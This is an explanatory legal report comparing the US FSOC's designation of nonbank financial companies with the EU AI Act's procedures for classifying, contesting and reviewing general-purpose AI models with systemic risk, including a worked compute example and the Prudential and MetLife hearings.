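# Contesting, reviewing and ending the designation of AI models as systemic risks

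## What designation means in finance and in the EU AI Act

Designation is an authority's decision that a named company or AI model is systemically important or presents systemic risk. The decision brings extra duties. In the United States, the procedure dates from 2010 and covers financial companies other than banks. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a comparable status for AI, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market, called providers, must test the models, manage their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

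A provider may think that its model should never have been designated, or that the designation is no longer justified. The AI Act has rules for both situations, but they are short and new. The American procedure for financial companies is the obvious comparison because it is older and designations under it have ended. The authority in charge designated four companies, and none of them was still designated at the end of 2018.

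### Nonbank financial companies in the United States

Some of the firms whose troubles did the most damage in the crisis of 2007–09 were not banks, and the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank groups, had no comparable authority over them. The best-known is the insurer AIG, which the US government rescued in September 2008. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The council brings the heads of the financial regulators together under the Treasury Secretary. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) traces its power to designate to that crisis, when distress at large, heavily indebted and poorly regulated nonbanks "devastated the financial system". Congress also wanted to stop shareholders and creditors from counting on a government rescue.

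Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives FSOC two alternative grounds for designating a company:

- material financial distress at the company could pose a threat to US financial stability; or
- the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could pose such a threat.

The word "could" makes the standard easy to meet. Under the first ground, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) assumes the company is in distress and works out what damage would follow. Its 2019 guidance also required it to estimate how likely the distress was. FSOC dropped that requirement in 2023, reasoning that Congress had never imposed it and that making the estimate could itself start a run on the company. FSOC also lowered the threshold for a "threat". In 2019 it required severe damage to the broader economy, but in 2023 it decided that events that could substantially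 impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity were enough.

Section 113 also lists factors that FSOC must consider, among them the company's leverage, its reliance on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit and how closely other regulators already supervise it. There is no formula, and no size that triggers designation automatically. At least two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must vote for a designation, which means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. The company can ask for a hearing before the final vote.

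After that vote, the Federal Reserve supervises the company alongside any regulators it already has. Under section 165, the Federal Reserve also sets stricter standards for the company on matters such as capital, liquidity, risk management and a plan for winding the company down.

FSOC designated AIG and General Electric Capital Corporation (GE Capital, the lending arm of the industrial group) in July 2013, the insurer Prudential Financial in September 2013 and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. In all four cases it relied on the first ground, the harm that the company's distress would cause.

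### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Most of the AI Act regulates AI by its use, with heavier duties for systems in areas such as recruitment or medical devices. This approach doesn't suit general-purpose models well, because one model can be built into thousands of products with different uses. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for such models, and the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* determine which of them are subject to extra duties.

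A *general-purpose AI model* displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. In its answers to providers' questions, the European Commission uses a working test that a model meets if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the deciding criterion is the model's generality.

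*High-impact capabilities* are capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model can fall below it without changing if competitors release better models.

The Act's definition of *systemic risk* has three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products other companies build on it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 51*, gives these examples: easier access to biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of human control, models that copy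 themselves or train other models, and large-scale disinformation.

### Two routes to the status

A model can acquire the status without anyone deciding to give it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

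Compute stands in for capability, and the preamble calls it only "one of the relevant approximations". The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. Compute is a convenient measure because a provider has to set aside the hardware before training begins, and so knows the figure early. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, and may try to rebut the presumption in the same notification. A model below 10^25 could in principle also have high-impact capabilities, but other technical tools and benchmarks would have to establish this. The European Commission does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or to take on the extra duties unless it has designated their model.

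The presumption works well only if the threshold is updated as the field advances. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the Act, argues that the threshold suited a time when only a handful of models exceeded it, and points to estimates that hundreds will do so within a few years. Article 51 obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and the Commission has said that it could raise the figure or add further thresholds so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models. The text as it stood on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the amending law that took effect that day, which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the threshold unchanged. The longer the threshold stays the same, the more models the law will presume to be among the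 most advanced when they plainly are not, and the more important the procedures for getting out of the classification will become.

The other route is designation in the strict sense. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission may also designate a model that it discovers without having received a notification. To use its general power it must find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first route, taking into account the seven criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a copy of the Act's Annex XIII:

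- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's adaptability to new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
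- the number of registered end-users.

Annex XIII does not weight these criteria. The last two also fit poorly with the others, since they measure how widely a model has spread, which indicates little about its abilities. The Act is unclear on whether the Commission could designate a very popular model with middling abilities. The preamble suggests so, because it treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the definition of systemic risk suggests otherwise, because it covers only risks specific to those capabilities. More detailed rules might have settled this, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had moved the criteria for designation down its list of work for the year.

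The reassessment procedure in Article 52(5), as worded, covers models that the Commission has designated but not models that hold systemic-risk status through the compute presumption.

### The duties and the Commission's powers

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under the Act, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training data. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of four more. The provider must:

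- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, from development through to use;
- track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

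A provider can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice, and most of the relevant providers have signed one, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, seek access to a model for its own evaluations, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the €15 million figure appears in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, but it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026,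 less than a month after gaining these powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents.

A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. The European Commission treats every version that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the initial, most expensive stage of training) as a single model. A product launched under a new name may therefore legally be an older model that is still in the transition period. Systemic-risk status likewise applies to every version from the same training run, whatever the provider calls it.

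### Failure in one system, capability in the other

FSOC designates companies mainly for the harm their failure would do, while the AI Act classifies models mainly for what they can do. FSOC based all four of its designations on distress, although the second ground in Section 113 doesn't require failure. Under the AI Act, the compute presumption concerns only capability, but Annex XIII also considers the number of users.

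A financial company can sell a division, replace its short-term debt or shrink, and then plausibly argue for release because its collapse would do less damage. A provider has no equally natural way to make a trained model less capable, and little commercial reason to want one, so its argument would more plausibly rest on changes in the field around the model. FSOC also designates a whole company, whereas under the AI Act a provider with several models may have the extra duties for only one of them.

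The European Commission and FSOC both look at how much harm there could be and set aside the precautions that make it improbable. The Commission holds that safety measures generally do not remove a model's systemic-risk status, because a well-guarded model still presents systemic risk, only at an acceptable level. Under FSOC's 2023 position on the likelihood of distress, a company similarly gains little by showing that it is unlikely to fail. A regulator can instead consider how likely the harm is, as FSOC did in its 2019 guidance.

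### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property. Searches of the public record up to late November 2026 found neither an official list nor an official statement that none exists. By comparison, FSOC named each company it designated and published its reasons.

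A current list would show when a model is added and when it is removed after a successful rebuttal or reassessment. Without one, outsiders depend on what providers choose to disclose. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients of its August requests on safety either, although Mondaq notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. If a provider undercounts its compute or never notifies the Commission, the public has no list to check for the missing model.

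## Contesting the presumption when a model is notified

The compute presumption takes effect without a Commission decision, so a provider that disagrees with it must raise the objection itself. It does so when it notifies the Commission of the model under Article 52(1), and it may not get another opportunity. Article 52(2) allows the provider to argue, with its notification, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Article 52(3) covers the rejection of those arguments.

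Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The procedure did not change in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them.

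### When the two weeks begin

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most. For a large training run, the two-week period normally starts before training does, when "it becomes known" that the model will cross the threshold.

The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period begins. If it doesn't, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, since its own later fine-tuning adds to the total. A provider has to notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, so a company whose plans range from 0.9 to 1.3 × 10^25 would be unwise to wait until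 it is certain.

The phrase "it becomes known" leaves open who has to know. An engineer may have the estimate weeks before the board approves the training run. The guidelines link notification to the estimate rather than to approval, which suggests that the date of the engineer's estimate counts, and a provider would do well to record it.

It is also unclear how to count the days. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), time periods under the AI Act start on the working day after the event. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But its first article limits it to model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, and a notification is neither. It also treats a digital document as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, so if the regulation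 does apply, a provider that files on the last evening could be late. It is safest to count from the event itself and file a few days early.

A provider that doesn't notify takes a much larger risk. The Commission can designate the model when it finds out, can fine the provider, and regards the extra duties as having applied since the model met the condition. The provider may also be unable to request reassessment later. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52(5) makes reassessment available for designations under Article 52(4), but the Commission's power to designate a model it discovers itself comes from Article 52(1).

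### What the provider files

The notification can be short. The European Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page requires providers to submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure filing platform.

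To rebut the presumption, a provider must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" under Article 52(2) that, because of "its specific characteristics", the model presents no systemic risks. It can do so by showing that the model doesn't have, or won't have, high-impact capabilities, since systemic risk in the Act's sense depends on them. The burden of proof is on the provider, as the law firm Orrick's commentary *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) also notes.

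In principle, a provider could instead concede the capabilities and argue that its model is harmless for some other reason. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist but gives no example of a characteristic that would be enough. It discusses only one such argument, that existing or planned safety measures have removed the risk, and rejects it. Until the Commission gives an example, a rebuttal about capabilities is the only kind that providers can plan with any confidence.

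For that kind, the European Commission says the provider should include whatever it knows at the time about the model's achieved or expected capabilities. This includes benchmark results or, if the model doesn't exist yet, forecasts of them. A provider can make such forecasts with a scaling analysis, in which it trains smaller versions, measures how their scores rise with compute and extends the curve to the planned size. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to describe:

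- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, how the provider selected and processed the data, and the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model is likely to use and its expected context length (how much text it can take in at once).

These details let the Commission check a forecast against the model's planned design. A low predicted score is less convincing if the provider plans to give the model a long context window and software tools, because both may let it do more than the benchmark measures.

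The Commission then asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification" and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 therefore has a better case than one at 2 × 10^26. If a provider notifies before training, its model may not come out for a year, by which time the best models will probably have improved, but the guidelines still compare it with the leading models on the day of notification. A model that would match those leaders has a weak case, even if newer models would surpass it by the time it is released.

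### Waiting for the Commission

The European Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission says it will follow its general rules of procedure here. The more detailed safeguards in its 2026 implementing regulation, such as a minimum of 21 days to answer preliminary findings, are for proceedings about fines. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines guarantee the provider a set number of days to answer a draft rejection.

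Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on a provider's rebuttal, and the Commission's silence doesn't count as acceptance. By contrast, the amending law of July 2026 gives the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request to investigate certain AI systems.

The lack of a deadline matters because a rebuttal doesn't suspend the extra duties. If the European Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only on the day it informs the provider, so even a provider that is right must carry them out for as long as the Commission takes to agree.

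An early filing reduces this burden. The duties begin when the model meets the condition, and a model notified before training hasn't yet used 10^25 operations. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal before training passes that point, the duties should never begin. The guidelines don't discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from the dates they use.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to train a text model called Alder, with 150 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Pre-training will take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning will add about 0.1 × 10^25, for a total of about 1.9 × 10^25.

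The company's engineers finish this estimate on Friday 15 January 2027. If the two weeks for notifying run from that day, the deadline is Friday 29 January. If the working-day rule applies, the two weeks start on Monday 18 January and end on Monday 1 February. The company files on 25 January, before either deadline. It attaches a rebuttal with benchmark forecasts from four smaller training runs, which put Alder well behind the leading models of that month.

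Pre-training starts on 1 March and lasts 90 days at a steady 2 × 10^23 operations a day. Alder therefore crosses the threshold after 50 days, on about 20 April. The date of the Commission's decision then determines how long the company has the extra duties:

| Date of decision | Outcome | Period in which the extra duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2027 | Acceptance | None, unless the facts change or the Commission designates Alder |
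| 30 June 2027 | Acceptance | 20 April to 30 June 2027 |
| 30 June 2027 | Rejection | From 20 April 2027 onwards |

To accept on 6 April, the Commission would have to decide in ten weeks, and nothing obliges it to decide that quickly. The company would be prudent to have its compliance work ready by 20 April, whatever it expects the Commission to decide.

### Forecasts or test results

Test results from the finished model would be better evidence than forecasts, but most providers have to rely on forecasts because anyone who plans a run above the threshold must notify before there is a model to test. Only a provider whose total compute passes 10^25 late in development will have results in time. For instance, a model planned at 9 × 10^24 might pass the threshold during an unexpectedly long round of fine-tuning, and its provider could then submit actual scores within the two weeks.

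The rule that gives the Commission early warning also makes providers contest the presumption when their evidence is weakest. The Commission can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and because the provider bears the burden of proof, doubts about a forecast count against the provider.

A provider that argues early may avoid the duties altogether, and if it is rejected before the training run starts, it can still change its plans. If Alder's developer cut the training data to 9 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9.1 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply. Alder would probably be a worse model, and the company would have to decide whether avoiding the duties was worth that.

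### Whether a rebuttal can follow the notification

The wording of the Act weighs against a provider notifying first without addressing risk, then contesting the status once it has test results. Article 52(2) allows the provider to present its arguments "with its notification", and the preamble, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, uses the phrase "in the context of that notification". The guidelines likewise call for the information available at that time. The European Commission's list of documents to send through EU SEND includes notifications under Article 52(2) and requests for reassessment under Article 52(5), but no separate rebuttal.

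Some arguments favour allowing a late rebuttal. Article 52 does not expressly forbid one, and the status is supposed to single out the most advanced models. Keeping it for a model that tests show to be mediocre does not serve that aim. It is also hard to defend as fair a rule that lets a provider challenge the presumption only before the decisive evidence exists. No known court ruling addresses the question.

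The strict reading still seems better, because the words "with its notification" would have no effect if a provider could file at any time. On that reading, the Commission might choose to consider late arguments, but the provider couldn't require it to. Reassessment wouldn't help, because it is for models the Commission has already designated. It is doubtful that the provider could get around this by notifying the same model again, because the Commission treats everything a provider derives from one pre-training run as a single model.

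A provider can still add to a rebuttal that is already on file. If the Commission is inclined to reject the rebuttal, the provider has a right to respond to the draft decision, and by then it may have test results to include. A provider that might want to contest the status should therefore file the best forecast it can with the notification, say which tests it will run and when, and send the results as they arrive. The Commission doesn't have to wait for the results, and it can reject a rebuttal that is little more than a placeholder.

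### Contest or comply

Article 52 does not penalise a provider for an unsuccessful challenge. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the provider is released from the four extra duties for as long as that acceptance holds. A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence may gain more, because the Act exempts such models from certain documentation duties only if they don't present systemic risk.

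A successful rebuttal benefits a provider less if it already has another model with systemic-risk status. The European Commission accepts that a provider may develop some risk-reduction measures once and apply them to all its models, so removing one model from the regime may save little. The benefit also shrinks the longer the Commission takes to decide, since the provider has to set up its testing and security in the meantime. If the rebuttal fails, the provider can use that work to comply.

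Contesting the presumption also has a commercial disadvantage, because the provider has to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, probably while its sales staff are telling customers that it competes with those models. The Commission can read the provider's launch announcement and will take account of published benchmark scores.

A rebuttal makes the most sense for a company with a single model that is slightly above the threshold and clearly behind the leading models, especially if the company can file well before training starts. A developer whose model is meant to lead the field can realistically only accept the status.

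### When the facts change after acceptance

After an acceptance, the European Commission will require the provider to notify again if any of the facts behind the decision changes substantially, or if the provider learns that such a change is coming. The same applies if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The provider must then supply all the relevant information, and the Commission may change the acceptance to a rejection.

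The guidelines don't define a substantial change or set a time limit for the new notification, though two weeks is a sensible assumption. The details the Commission advises providers to include in the rebuttal are a good guide to which changes to watch for. If Alder's developer won acceptance with a forecast for a model that used no tools, then in October 2027 trained it further, and at length, to operate software by itself, both the compute and the expected capabilities would have changed.

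Under the guidelines, a model "becomes" one with systemic risk when the Commission reverses an acceptance. This suggests that the duties start at the reversal, whereas an ordinary rejection confirms duties that have applied since the model crossed the threshold. The guidelines make no exception for a provider that obtained its acceptance with misleading information, although it would be odd if such a provider were free of these duties for the period before the reversal.

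Even if nothing changes, an acceptance doesn't prevent the Commission from designating the model later under Annex XIII.

### Known rebuttals

A brief search of the public record up to late November 2026 found no rebuttal filed by a provider and no decision accepting or rejecting one. Mondaq's account of the Commission's first formal requests for information, sent in August 2026, covers security, outside evaluations, monitoring after release, copyright and training-data summaries, but mentions no dispute about a model's status.

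The lack of published decisions is weak evidence that no provider has tried to rebut the presumption. Providers file confidentially, and Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals. The Commission may already have decided several cases. If so, it knows what kind of forecast it finds convincing, but the next provider to prepare a rebuttal has only the guidelines to work from.

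## The right to be heard before a designation

In a designation, the authority makes a case against the company or model and the company then answers it, whereas a provider that wants to rebut the compute presumption has to present its arguments first. How well the company can answer depends on when it learns of the case and how much of the evidence it sees. FSOC has detailed rules on both, and two insurers, Prudential and MetLife, have gone through the full procedure. The AI Act has very few such rules for designations under Article 52(4), so a provider's rights come mainly from general EU law.

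### From first notice to final vote

Section 113 and FSOC's regulations set the binding deadlines, while FSOC's 2023 guidance describes the steps it expects to follow. CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of US regulations still included that guidance on 24 August 2026. FSOC proposed replacing the guidance in March 2026, but the proposal would leave the hearing procedures unchanged (Federal Register, 2026).

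In Stage 1 of a review by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), staff make a preliminary analysis of the company using public information and what its existing regulators know. Under the council's guidance, the company receives notice at least 60 days before the members vote on whether to continue the review. The company may submit information but doesn't have to, and it can ask to meet the staff and to have a list of the main public sources they are using. Staff also tell the company which risks they have found so far, so that it has a chance to reduce them and avoid designation.

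If the members vote to continue, Stage 2 begins with a written notice and a request for information. The request can cover confidential matters such as funding terms, strategic plans and the company's exposures to particular trading partners. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) gives the company at least 30 days to submit written arguments against being considered for designation. The company can also meet staff, and FSOC expects its Deputies Committee, made up of senior officials from the member agencies, to agree to a meeting if the company asks. Meanwhile, FSOC encourages the company's main regulator to deal with the risk itself. If the regulator or the company does enough to address the risk, FSOC expects to drop the case.

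FSOC must tell the company when it considers the evidence complete, and then has 180 days to propose a designation. If it misses that deadline, the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Proposed and final determinations; notice and opportunity for an evidentiary hearing* requires it to send a new notice of consideration before proposing one.

FSOC proposes a designation by a two-thirds majority and sends the company a written explanation. The company can request a nonpublic hearing before the members take a final vote, which needs the same majority. If they designate the company, FSOC gives it written reasons, where practicable at least one business day before the announcement. It also publishes an explanation without the confidential parts. FSOC doesn't name a company under review before the final vote, but it will confirm a review that the company has already announced.

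### The statutory time limits

Section 113(e), as printed in the US Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), sets these limits for the period after a proposal:

- The company has 30 days from receiving the proposal to request a hearing in writing.
- FSOC must schedule the hearing for no later than 30 days after it receives the request.
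- FSOC must notify the company of its final decision within 60 days of the hearing.
- If the company doesn't request a hearing in time, FSOC must notify it of the decision within 10 days of the end of the request period.

A contested case should therefore take at most 120 days from proposal to decision. The hearing rules can add a week, because FSOC counts the 60 days from when it receives any material the company files after an oral hearing. The 2023 guidance also allows FSOC to waive the deadline for holding the hearing if the company asks, since the hearing is for the company's benefit.

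Section 113(f) lets FSOC waive or change these requirements in an emergency. Its members must find, by the same two-thirds majority, that this is necessary or appropriate to prevent or mitigate a threat the company poses to financial stability. FSOC must tell the company within 24 hours, and the company then has 10 days to request a hearing to contest the waiver. FSOC must hold the hearing within 15 days of the request and decide within 30 days of the hearing. The company may therefore be heard only after FSOC has acted.

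### What happens at a hearing

A company that asks in time has a right to a written hearing, in which it can submit a memorandum of its legal and factual objections, with exhibits such as sworn statements and data. An oral hearing is at FSOC's discretion. Under FSOC's *Hearing Procedures for Proceedings Under Title I or Title VIII*, the company must explain in its request why it should have one, and a majority of the voting members must agree. In 2013, FSOC refused to make oral hearings a right but said in the Federal Register that it would generally grant a timely request.

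The company files its written material at least 10 days before an oral hearing and may add to it within 7 days after the hearing. Its officers and lawyers can testify and argue its case, and the members can question them. A majority of the members can instead decide that representatives will conduct the hearing, though any member may still attend in person.

The company has no right to question anyone in return. The federal rules of evidence don't apply, and there is no discovery, the procedure a party to a US lawsuit uses to obtain the other side's documents. The American Insurance Association, a trade group, asked FSOC to give companies copies of the materials behind a proposed designation and let them question the staff who had written the analysis. FSOC declined, saying the notice of the proposed designation would already explain the basis for it.

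That answer is only partly convincing, because an explanation lets a company dispute FSOC's reasoning but may not let it check the calculations. Suppose FSOC concludes that an insurer in distress would have to sell bonds so quickly that prices would fall 4%. The insurer can call the figure implausible, but without the assumptions and data it can't show where the estimate went wrong.

### Prudential in 2013

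FSOC voted to propose Prudential's designation on 3 June 2013, by 7–2 according to ABI. Edward DeMarco, acting director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and Roy Woodall, the council's independent member with insurance expertise, voted against. Prudential was the only one of the three companies in that round to contest its proposal, and FSOC met in July to consider the challenge, as Wink's *FSOC Meets to Consider Prudential's Challenge to Non-Bank SIFI Designation* (2013) reported. FSOC finalized the designation on 19 September by the same 7–2 vote, with DeMarco and Woodall again opposed, according to Bloomberg's *Prudential Financial Gets Systemic Risk Label in 7-2 Vote*.

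FSOC keeps hearing submissions confidential, so the dispute is easiest to follow in the majority's reasons and the dissents. The majority argued that distress at Prudential could spread through its derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets or rates. The firms on the other side of those contracts could lose money when they unwound them, and the largest of these firms had other significant exposures to Prudential, according to passages quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Tangled up in Pru* (2013).

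DeMarco didn't dispute that such exposures existed, but he thought they were too small to matter because no large financial institution had more than a trivial part of its equity at risk. He also thought FSOC had given too little weight to Prudential's stable liabilities, good assets and strong capital. Carrier Management (2013) reported that Woodall found too little support for the conclusion that distress at the company could threaten financial stability. John Huff, a state insurance regulator who sat on the council without a vote, also dissented.

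The designation passed 7–2, and seven votes was the minimum it needed. FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination* (2013) records that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission recused herself and that the nine other voting members took part. By law, the threshold is based on all voting members then serving, so her recusal had the same effect as a vote against. If the hearing had changed the mind of one member of the majority, the designation would have failed.

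Prudential had 30 days to challenge the decision in court. According to American Banker's *Prudential Drops Attempt to Overturn Systemic Designation*, it chose not to and instead committed to working with the Federal Reserve on standards suited to insurers.

### MetLife in 2014

MetLife had much longer to make its case before the proposal. FSOC told the company on 16 July 2013 that it was under consideration, and more than a year of exchanges followed, according to Colodny Fass' *Financial Stability Oversight Council Names MetLife for Consolidated Supervision*. FSOC's members voted on 4 September 2014 to propose designation.

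From then on, MetLife used nearly all the time the rules allowed. According to FSOC, it requested written and oral hearings on 3 October, filed its written case on 16 October, appeared before the full council on 3 November and sent further material on 10 November, the deadline. FSOC made the designation final on 18 December, 105 days after proposing it.

FSOC's case depended mainly on two transmission channels, routes by which one company's distress could harm the wider financial system. Firms with direct exposures to MetLife could suffer losses, and markets could be damaged if MetLife had to sell assets quickly. MetLife answered partly by arguing that the higher capital requirements resulting from designation could have severe consequences for the company, its shareholders and its customers. According to MetLife's later court brief, its chief executive told the hearing in confidence that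 the company had hired a firm to assess the effects of designation and look at ways of breaking up the group. FSOC declined to consider those effects because the Dodd-Frank Act didn't expressly require a cost-benefit analysis.

In court, MetLife also accused FSOC of speculating, ignoring accepted methods of risk analysis and assuming without evidence that state insurance regulators would be ineffective in a crisis. FSOC replied that these claims contradicted the statutory test, which requires only that a company's distress "could pose a threat", and that judges should defer to its predictions.

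Two FSOC members, Woodall and North Dakota insurance commissioner Adam Hamm, dissented from the final designation. Woodall rejected the analysis of forced asset sales, which he took to be the main basis for the decision, because he thought it relied on implausible scenarios and a poor understanding of insurance products and state regulation. Hamm had no vote, and this time FSOC had a comfortable majority for designation.

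MetLife also complained that FSOC had not given it access to the full record. FSOC was following its own rules, which exclude discovery. Those rules are a problem when the dispute is about how policyholders and markets would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened, because the case then rests mostly on assumptions and data, which a company can't fully challenge without the full record. The courts never settled the point, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2016) rescinded the designation on other grounds.

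### Can the hearing change the result?

Neither hearing changed the outcome. Two cases are too few to prove that hearings are useless, but there are good reasons to expect them to succeed rarely. Bipartisan Policy Center's *What to Watch for FSOC's December 18 Meeting* noted before the final vote that MetLife had argued its case to the same members who had voted for the proposal. Those members had already read the staff analysis and endorsed it by a two-thirds majority. The staff committee responsible for that analysis also presented it at the final meeting, according to FSOC's minutes. Because the test is what a company's distress "could" do, a member who had accepted the scenario in September could treat most of MetLife's evidence as showing only that the scenario was unlikely.

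Still, the second vote has some value. Designation again requires two-thirds of the council, so the company can block it without persuading a majority. Prudential needed to change only one vote. A hearing is most likely to matter when the vote is that close, or when the company has a new fact, such as the completed sale of a risky business, that lets members change their position without admitting they were wrong before.

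The hearing can also affect a later court challenge. MetLife gave FSOC evidence about costs, but FSOC refused to consider it, and the judge cited that refusal as one of the reasons for rescinding the designation. For a company that expects to lose the final vote, putting evidence on the record may be the best use of a hearing.

A company probably has its best chance of persuading FSOC itself in Stages 1 and 2, before any member has voted for designation and while FSOC can still drop the case without a public explanation. The simplest way to make the hearing more effective would be to give the company the assumptions and data behind the proposal. Having a separate panel hear the case would remove more of the members' bias towards their earlier vote, but Congress made the members personally responsible for the decision, and they would still have to cast the final vote.

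### Designation by the Commission

Under Article 52(4) of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. In the Commission's consolidated text, that paragraph doesn't mention advance notice, a hearing or a deadline.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person, including a company, the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. A designation is such a measure because it names one provider's model and brings extra duties, so the provider has a right to be heard first. Article 41 also gives the provider access to its file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy, and obliges the institution to give reasons for its decision.

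The Court of Justice applied the same principles before the Charter existed. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission had relied on a group of experts when it refused to let a university import an electron microscope duty-free. The rules gave the university no chance to put its case to the Commission. The Court held the decision invalid and said these safeguards matter even more when an authority has wide discretion over technical questions. That reasoning fits a Commission decision about an AI model's capabilities well, particularly one that starts with an alert from scientists.

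Article 94 of the AI Act also gives providers of general-purpose models the more specific procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to comment before taking a measure, state the exact grounds for the measure and tell the company how to challenge it. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

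The ten-day minimum under Article 94 probably applies to designations, though this is debatable. The article's wording isn't limited to enforcement measures, and a provider needs to be heard about a designation as much as about an order to fix a product. But the article is in the part of the Act on supervision and enforcement, and the Commission could argue that classifying a model is neither. Even if the minimum doesn't apply, the Charter requires a realistic opportunity to respond, and ten working days may be too short for a provider that has to rerun capability tests. The 21-day minimum in the Commission's 2026 implementing regulation doesn't apply to designations.

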